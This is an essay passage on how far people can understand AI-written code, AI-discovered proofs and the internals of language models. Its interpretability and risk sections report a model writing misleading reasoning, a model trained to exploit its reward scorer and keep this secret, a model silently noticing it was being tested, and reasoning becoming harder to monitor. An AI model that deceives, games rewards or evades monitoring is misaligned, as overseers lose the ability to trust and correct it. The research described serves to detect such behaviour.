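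Arbesman attributes this to the way systems grow, not to carelessness. Engineers add new code on top of old code because replacing it all would be expensive and risky, and they connect systems that used to be separate. They also have to handle exceptions. A calendar program needs rules for leap years, time zones, and governments that change the clocks at a few weeks' notice. Each rule is simple, but together they can interact in more ways than anyone can test. A program with 30 on-off settings has over a billion combinations, and testing one every second would take 34 years.

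He recommends that engineers study such systems the way naturalists study wildlife, by collecting odd failures and making small changes to see what happens. Engineers at Netflix switched off their own servers at random to find out what would break. This method may be the best anyone can do, and it is close to the biological approach that Vinge listed as a sign of the Singularity. But it mainly shows how a system tends to behave, so engineers who use it will probably miss something that happens once in ten years.

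A person wrote each line of the systems Arbesman describes and presumably knew what it was for. That is becoming less common. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers reviewed it. A year later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said AI was writing 90% of the code there.

These figures record who wrote the code, and people may still understand code they did not write. Code is also much easier to read than the inside of a neural network, so in most cases somebody could understand it given enough time, but they may not have enough. An engineer who reviewed 500 lines in two hours had about 14 seconds per line. If her share grew eightfold, as the amount of code Anthropic's staff merge each day has, she would have less than two seconds per line in those two hours.

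### Trials of what programmers learn

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment on how much programmers learn when AI helps them. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for handling several tasks at once. They all wrote two small features with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct answer for them, and the other half worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had just used.

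The engineers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill people most need to check AI-written code. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them alone, which probably helped them learn. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

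Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole task, or kept asking the AI to fix their errors, mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked it only about concepts, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 65% or more. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway.

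The trial was small, and the quiz came right after the task, so it can't show what anyone would know a year later. The trial also tested a chat assistant, and an agent that does the whole job on its own would presumably teach an engineer even less. The company sells the kind of tool that seemed to do the harm, so it had no obvious motive to find this result.

Bastani and colleagues had found similar results in a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot solved more of the practice problems, but scored 17% lower than other students on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

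*Echoes of AI*, a trial by Borg and colleagues (2025), tested whether developers could work with code that someone else had written using AI, and its results are more encouraging. Some of its 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, added a feature to a web application with or without AI. Other developers then extended that code without AI. They were not significantly slower when the code had been written with AI, and their own work was about as good.

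The results of the two programming trials are compatible, because an engineer can learn little from code that AI wrote for her and still leave it readable enough for a colleague. If so, distributed understanding can survive for a while, as long as enough colleagues can read code. They learned to do that mostly by writing code and fixing their own mistakes, and the Anthropic trial suggests that people who delegate this work to AI learn less. An afternoon-long trial can't show what happens when a whole generation of programmers learns to program by delegating to AI.

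### What survival so far can show

People have long depended on economies, aircraft and software that nobody fully understands, and most have come to no great harm from it. That is good evidence that such dependence need not end in disaster, but weaker evidence of how large the risk is. If a kind of system had a 9% chance of catastrophe every year, it would still have about a 6% chance of running for 30 years without one. A 30-year record without a catastrophe therefore rules out very high risks but leaves open some that most people would find alarming.

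The record also comes from systems that had advantages future ones may lack. Most parts had someone who understood them, and people could usually stop the system long enough to examine it. None of the parts acted to avoid being stopped. The fund's program had no plan for getting around the exchange's five-second pause, but a machine with its own goals might have one.

The mistakes were also small enough to learn from. After the flash crash, exchanges could cancel the worst trades, and regulators could spend almost five months working out what had gone wrong while daily life continued. They would not have had that much time if the food supply had failed in the same way.

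## Whether people can learn what stronger machines discover

Investigators took months to work out what the trading programs of 2010 had done together, even though the programs were simple. A program that outperforms everyone at its task may be harder to explain, but people have more to gain from studying it. Board games were an early test of how much people can learn from such programs, because programs have beaten the best players for years and players keep complete records of their games.

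### Move 37 and what Go players learned

On 10 March 2016 in Seoul, Lee Sedol played the second of five games of Go against AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind. On move 37 AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Go teachers discouraged this move because it lets the opponent build secure territory along the side. DeepMind's engineers later found that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

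Professionals later said the move traded some territory at the side for influence over the centre. But commentators can find reasons for almost anything a winner does, so this explanation is weak evidence that they had learned much from the move. An improvement in their own play would be stronger evidence.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this with more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They graded each move with KataGo, a program stronger than any human, by comparing the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the best move KataGo could find. The grades hardly rose for 66 years, though the researchers had expected gradual progress, and then climbed steeply after AlphaGo had beaten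 Lee and other superhuman programs had appeared in 2017.

Players also became more adventurous. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that created a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records. Before the programs arrived, these moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' scale, so trying something new was usually a worse choice. Afterwards they scored only about 0.09 points lower, even though the other moves had improved too.

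Professionals had evidently learned something they could apply in new positions, not just memorised what the programs recommended. When the researchers left out the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the rest still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also gave better replies immediately after an opponent departed from the program's preferred line.

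The study has no comparison group of professionals who didn't use the programs, but it's hard to think of another cause for such a sudden change. The use of KataGo to grade moves is a bigger worry, because KataGo misjudges some kinds of position, and a player who copied its mistakes would get better grades for them. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones while distracting it with moves elsewhere, a danger that most human players would have noticed. So people can learn to beat a superhuman program, at least until somebody fixes the fault, though Pelrine learned the method from researchers who had trained another program to find it.

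The grades also don't show whether players could explain why their new moves were good. A professional who has tried a move against a program a thousand times may only have a feel for when it works.

### Teaching chess grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that were new to people and then teach them to human players. The journal PNAS published the work in 2025.

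AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers before it chooses a move. The researchers looked for the simplest pattern in those numbers that was stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along the lines it rejected, and treated each pattern as a concept. They kept only concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They also tried to teach each concept to another program by example, and dropped it if that program did not get better at choosing AlphaZero's moves.

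Four grandmasters then took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which put them among the best players alive. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of the first 52 puzzles and 24 of the 52 new ones. The most improved grandmaster went from none of 12 to five, and the least improved solved one more puzzle than before.

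In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop to a different square, where a pawn could chase it away, before bringing it to the good one. This took two moves instead of one, but the pawn's advance weakened the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster understood this when he saw the calculations, and called the move clever. In another position AlphaZero advanced the pawns in front of its own king, which a grandmaster described as "not natural". The grandmasters could follow both plans, even though the plans break rules that chess teachers give their pupils.

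They did not learn everything. One found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards. Several mentioned the right move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because they trusted their old habits more.

The trial was very small, and no group practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last round. A more important limitation for Vinge's claim is that Schut and colleagues had already dropped every concept they could not teach to another program, and those are the ones people seem most likely to find impossible to learn. The experiment shows that very gifted people can learn some of what a superhuman program has discovered, but it doesn't measure how much they cannot learn.

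### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematics is a cleaner test than chess of whether people can be sure of a result and still not understand it, because a mathematician can be certain that a theorem is true, while a chess player can only be fairly sure that a move is good.

Mathematicians first had to face a proof they could not fully check themselves in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any flat map. They showed that any map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and a computer then spent about 1,200 hours ruling these out. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether this was a proof at all. Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, reading it through and checking every step, but here they had to trust a machine,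 much as a physicist trusts an instrument. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that another program had checked the whole argument, which reduced the worry about mistakes but made the proof no easier to survey.

However, mathematicians did understand the plan of the four-colour proof and left only the individual cases to the computer. Many were still unhappy with the proof. William Thurston, a leading geometer, argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that they wanted to understand the result, though they hardly doubted it. He thought the purpose of mathematics was to improve human understanding, and that proving theorems was one way to do that.

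Thurston had seen how a very productive mathematician can leave others behind. In the 1970s he proved so many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that other mathematicians soon abandoned the subject and told their students to avoid it. He thought plenty of work remained, but outsiders found his written results hard to follow. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas, and a large community formed around them.

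In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) defends a view like Thurston's against AI. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained which equations such formulas can solve, by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's argument, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks that AI may find many more proofs like Abel's, but that it has yet to show it can invent theories like Galois's. He also acknowledges that people write very long proofs, and his own work with colleagues on the stability of black holes runs to well over two thousand pages.

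### A counterexample that people explained in a day

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had used Claude Fable, one of the company's models. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post.

The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. According to the conjecture, if such a rule never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are. The counterexample is a rule that works on three numbers at a time, with a formula three lines long. It keeps neighbouring points apart, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can multiply fractions could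 confirm in a few minutes that these three points go to the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the whole counterexample with a proof assistant, a program that accepts or rejects each step of a proof. They report that other verifications appeared on the day of the announcement.

At that point people knew that the rule worked but not why. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that it looked like a "massive miracle" (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, on his blog What's new, 2026). About 1,300 quantities have to cancel out at once in a rule of this kind, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find one. But other mathematicians quickly found a geometric explanation, and Tao published his own version of it the day after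 the announcement.

His explanation starts from school algebra. The expression (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can be written as a simple factor times a quadratic in three ways, depending on which of the three factors stands alone. A rule that multiplies a simple factor by a quadratic therefore sends three different pairs to the same product. But pairs that differ only slightly have different products, as long as the simple factor and the quadratic have no root in common. If x − 1 stands alone, then after a slight change the factor standing alone still has its root near 1, not near 2 or 3. The rule therefore sends nearby pairs to different products but some distant pairs to the same one, which the conjecture had ruled out.

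Tao still had to show that the allowed pairs could be relabelled as the points of ordinary three-dimensional space. This works for only one of the three ways of restricting the pairs. He could prove it by calculation, but wrote that he lacked a "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" of why it happens. Using a different approach in *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen could explain which terms appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them. Tao's construction does produce those numbers.

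People therefore understood nearly all of this discovery almost at once and learned a new way to use a familiar operation. Tao doesn't explain how the model found the rule, and mathematicians didn't need to know that to use it.

People could also understand OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that nine outside mathematicians had verified the disproof.

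### Seventeen million lines

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was much harder to follow. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that a certain function equals zero only in particular places, which would imply that the prime numbers are spread as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, which covered both this hypothesis and a more general version. He did not publish a paper. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading one line every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would take a person more than 20 years.

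Checking the proof took a day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean, which Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published eight days before the release. Does the formal statement match the famous one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the statement as written? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Members of the Lean community found that the theorem matched a version of the hypothesis already in Lean's standard library, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a wrong argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein reran the checks on his university's computers and found no errors.

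People can be sure of a computer's proof without understanding it if they understand the program that checks it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code in Lean, called the kernel, applies basic rules of logic to each step of a proof. People understand the kernel, and have rewritten it in several programming languages to guard against bugs.

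Buzzard said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians knew the proof was correct, but "we just don't know what the proof is". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that even Alpöge acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

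Alpöge could still describe the general approach. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement about a simpler relative of the whole numbers, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge looked for a substitute and settled on a long chain of transformations. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that Claude then amazed him tens of times. In the one example he gave there, Claude suggested using a chain of √X links to study the primes up to a number X. That idea can be stated in a sentence, though few people could judge it.

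Much of the proof's length turned out to be unnecessary. Alpöge had said that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, and he expected that most of the material could be cut. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. The reader who would have needed 20 years could now finish in a little over five weeks. She might still not understand the proof, because Lean code spells out steps without showing which ones matter. The team also posted a longer edition of 300,000 lines that was meant to be more readable.

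Rubinstein wrote a guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems, and it had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and a few other results. It reduces the inequality to 13 simpler-looking statements, which it leaves unproved. Readers can see the outline of the argument and where the difficult parts are, but they have to rely on Lean for those parts.

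By early December nobody had published a complete account of the proof that people could read, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians had mostly learned general things about it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought at first glance that it used "completely different ingredients" from an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI had released the earlier proof in October with a 199-page explanation, in which researchers had found many ideas that people had already toyed with. Number theorists had also proved many results on the condition that the general Riemann hypothesis was true, and they could now drop that condition without knowing why it holds.

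The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who said that mathematics is about why things are true and that the proof did not explain this at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Thurston would probably have sympathised, but a correct proof that people can study seems better than one that stays in a company's files until somebody has time to write it up.

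Two more results followed within two weeks. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) described proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. Anthropic and OpenAI each released one, both with versions in Lean, so people had two arguments to compare. Then on 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether certain transformations of an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of it into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that the answer is no, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and that proof checkers accepted a formal version. Anthropic's paper is five pages long, so a famous problem that people had failed to solve for decades can evidently have a solution short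 enough for them to read.

### Goldfish or students

Vinge compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish, and Hanson answered that new concepts could probably be explained to people. A goldfish could not understand Riemann's question, let alone know that somebody had answered it. The Jacobian counterexample is good evidence for Hanson's view, since people understood nearly all of it in a day. The Go and chess studies also support him, though only for ideas that people managed to learn.

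The Riemann proof fits Vinge's mild claim better. For at least a few weeks, mathematicians had a proof that was harder to understand than most earlier ones, and not only because it was longer. They had to recover much of its plan from the code, whereas they had known the plan for proving the four-colour theorem from the start.

But a few weeks is a short time to understand a major proof, even one written by a human. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians took about three years to confirm that it was complete. Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of the abc conjecture in 2012, and years later most specialists still did not accept it, partly because they could not follow the crucial step, though the gap in ability between him and them is far smaller than the gap between people and goldfish. According to Torres, Aaronson expected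 mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas from the Riemann proof. If they still could not explain it after several decades, with capable machines trying to help them, Vinge's intuition would look much stronger.

The people who explained these results also used AI to help them do it, a possibility that neither Vinge nor Hanson discussed in 1998. Tao used a chatbot to talk through the Jacobian problem and confirm some of his calculations, and Rubinstein wrote his guide with AI. Mathematicians have become interpreters, like the human scientists in Chiang's story, but unlike those scientists, they can ask the machines for help.

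This help is useful only if the explanation matches the proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which came with both a written argument and a version in Lean. They showed that the two did not correspond, so the success of the Lean version did not guarantee that the written argument was right. A reader might study the explanation, be certain that the theorem is true, and still have learned the wrong reason for it. Yampolskiy's worry about believable but false explanations therefore applies even in mathematics, and even when nobody intends to mislead.

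Machines can also help people check one another's work. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the same hypothesis without AI. Conrad had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of its release, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

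People have so far shown that they can learn from stronger machines in the subjects where it is hardest for a machine to mislead them, mathematics and games. A reader or a program can test every step of a proof, which is why people could be sure of the Riemann proof the day after they first saw it. Games are nearly as easy to check, since a player who doubts a move can try it and see who wins. Most of what machines do for people is harder to check. A model that advises a hospital to close a ward can list its reasons, but no proof checker can confirm that closing the ward is right, and the hospital may not find out for years.

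Researchers and companies also choose which results to publish. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives one of the few full counts. A team including Javier Gómez-Serrano tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Someone who heard only about the 23 improvements would have thought the system far more reliable than it was. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have reached any one of the results in a few months.

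Human attention is selective too. Tao and others explained the Jacobian counterexample in a day because the problem was famous and the answer was short. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706, while Quanta counted 377, a figure Torres repeats. In mid-November Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the strictest checks on many of these, and checking takes much less time than understanding. Each result might be quite easy to explain to someone who spent a month on it, but most might still go unexplained because nobody has a month to spend on each one.

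Fewer people may be available to do this work in future. In *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, Tao told the journalist Elisabeth Bumiller that the rush of results was hurting young mathematicians, who might lose years of work when a machine solved their problem first. He and others want universities to put more weight on oral examinations, in which students must show they understand what they have written.

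Understanding a result is also different from understanding the machine that produced it. Gómez-Serrano's team could measure exactly how good each of AlphaEvolve's solutions was, but he said they did not know why the system did better when their instructions included encouragement such as "You can do this".

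## How much can be read from inside an AI system

An engineer wrote each rule in a payroll program, such as paying time and a half for work beyond 40 hours, so anyone who doubts a payslip can look up the rule that produced it. If the program worked better when someone typed "You can do this", a programmer would eventually find the reason in the code.

A language model has no such rules to look up. It is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations that depend on billions of numbers called parameters. Each artificial neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters, adds up the results and passes on a new number, its activation. The parameters start as random numbers. During training, a program measures how well the network predicts the next word of a text and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this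 an enormous number of times. Engineers write the training program, but they don't choose the final parameters, and there is no record of what any of them is for.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that researchers know exactly what a network does mathematically but not what it means. They have a large advantage over brain scientists because they can record every activation, rerun the same sentence as often as they like, and change a single number to see what happens.

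Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but many neurons responded to several seemingly unrelated things. One explanation is that networks represent concepts with combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, so a network could represent far more concepts than it has neurons. But looking only at neuron 1 isn't enough to tell a cat from a chair. Even looking at all three neurons isn't enough if "cat" and "bread" are active together, because "cat" and "chair" would activate the same three. This scheme therefore works only when few concepts are active at once.

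### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to untangle such combinations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They gave it the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital.

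The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's neurons. This network had 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, so each one often represents a single concept. To name a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it. If the passages all concern Texas, the feature probably represents Texas, though the name is only a person's best guess.

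They then traced which features strengthened which others. The Dallas features strengthened the Texas features, and these, together with features for capitals, strengthened features that make the model more likely to say "Austin". This was still only a hypothesis about Claude, because it described the imitation.

The researchers tested this by changing the activity inside Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. They also ran the sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

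This is strong evidence for the step through Texas, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have named California's capital. The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route. They could predict what the model would do, explain much of why, and change the result on purpose, but only for this one easy, nine-word sentence.

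### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude. They wrote that even in those cases they had found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They worked with an imitation of Claude built from parts that are easier to interpret. The imitation never matches Claude exactly, and nobody can interpret the difference. It also copies Claude's attention, the part of the network that moves information between words, without explaining it.

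That second gap limited one of their findings. The researchers asked Claude to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated this, but the researchers traced the 0.8 back to the user's 4. When they suggested a different answer, Claude changed its working to reach that one. This showed that the model's written reasoning was misleading, but the researchers couldn't say why it used the hint, because that would have required explaining its attention.

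The researchers also knew what they were looking for, while an auditor with a new model would not know whether it had a secret goal. In another test, they examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this secret. One feature related to those flaws was active for all 100 questions they tried in a short chat format, but for only one of the same questions without that format. The model also sometimes added rhymes that nobody had requested, a habit it had not been directly trained to have. Suppressing features of this kind cut the chance of an unrequested rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

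The paper's title matches one of the symptoms Vinge listed in 1998, though it appeared well after the ten or fifteen years he had suggested. Lindsey and colleagues chose the comparison with biology because evolution, like training, is a simple process that produces intricate results. That intricacy is a reason to expect slow progress rather than none, since doctors cured infections long before anyone could describe everything that happens in a bacterium.

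### Whether opacity comes with capability

Erden blames the opacity of AI systems on their current designs. He argues that today's networks have many more parameters than they need in theory and lack the modules that let engineers examine other machines part by part. His claim that their internal structure is totally incomprehensible is too strong, because researchers understood enough to change a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento by altering its internal activity. But if he is right about the cause, the modular designs he proposes might remove the opacity.

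In autumn 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that even current networks are much more readable than researchers had thought. Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counted each direction separately. He judged that about 90% of these directions had one main job, 7% had two related ones, and only 2–4% were not yet understood. He thought people had often failed to see what a neuron's examples had in common. One neuron responded to "pr", some scrambled web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

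Cammarata also found that bigger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. This suggests that the parts of a network become easier to understand as it becomes more capable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, likewise reported that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. They used these neurons to examine methods that developers sometimes use to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which someone who only asked the model questions might never discover.

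Mowshowitz thought people were too excited about Cammarata's result, partly because the 90% was not directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7%. The forum user testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, pointed out that nobody outside the big companies can tell whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs. Even someone who knew what each neuron does would still be far from knowing what the neurons will do together, as was true of the trading programs in the flash crash.

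More capable models seem harder to understand from their written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can monitor it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This doesn't contradict Cammarata, because neurons may be getting easier to label while more of the important work happens inside them, where nobody can simply read it.

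Nobody has yet built a modular system that can do what these models do, so Erden's view is untested. Some theorems show that there are things no method can do for every program, but they don't settle the question either, because it is about particular networks.

*The Beauty of Something Grown*, published in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, offers a hopeful precedent in the steam engine, which people used long before they understood it. Their attempts to understand it produced thermodynamics. But Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. Physicists could take a century because the engines changed slowly. AI models change faster. Claude 3.5 Haiku was five months old when Lindsey and colleagues published their study of it, and Anthropic's best models are now several generations newer.

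### From a full account to a running translation

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain its models completely, but this proved difficult. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. Both teams had reason to be discouraged. Astral Codex Ten recalls that different groups had mapped the same model and got different results, and that a feature thought to mean "God" could respond to text with no logical connection to religion.

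Researchers have had more success turning a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of the model being studied, one to describe a set of activations in words and the other to rebuild the activations from that description alone. An accurate reconstruction suggests that the description contained most of what mattered in the activations.

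But a description can help the painter without being true. Two people who practised together long enough might agree that "a sad horse" meant a red roof. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not directly reward explanations for being faithful or easy to interpret. They found that the explanations became more informative anyway, and checked their main cases with other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the explanations indicated that the model sometimes thought it was being tested but didn't say so. Auditors need to know this because a model that behaves well only during tests could pass all of them.

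Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitors of models in everyday use, but Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Other tools that turn a model's internal activity into words are also still changing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one by removing noisy data that had corrupted its readings, so some of what earlier users read from it was probably noise.

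### Safe because it is weak

People deciding whether to use a model have to work with these imperfect tools. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) examines the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

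Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

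METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The low risk is good news, but the main reason for confidence in it is that the models are not yet capable enough to do serious harm. That reason will expire, because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable as fast as it can. Their aims will then matter more, and METR's reviewers did not think the evidence about those aims could become the main reason for confidence.

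### Examining the people who decide

Engineers in dangerous industries write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Writing a good one used to show that the engineers understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this is no longer true, because companies are in a hurry and an AI can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands.

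One proposal is that whoever approves a system should have to demonstrate their own understanding. The approver would write a statement that she understands enough to make the decision. It would cover the system and its surroundings, the argument that it is safe, the decision itself, and why she framed the decision that way. She would show that she can explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise each of these. She would also list what she does not understand and say whether it matters.

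Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robot company that wants an AI agent to write code for machines working alongside people. They considered the risk that the agent might secretly work against the company. The exercise led them to change both the imaginary system and the argument for its safety, which suggests that the method is useful for more than documentation. They also devised tests for the decision-maker but have not yet given them to anyone.

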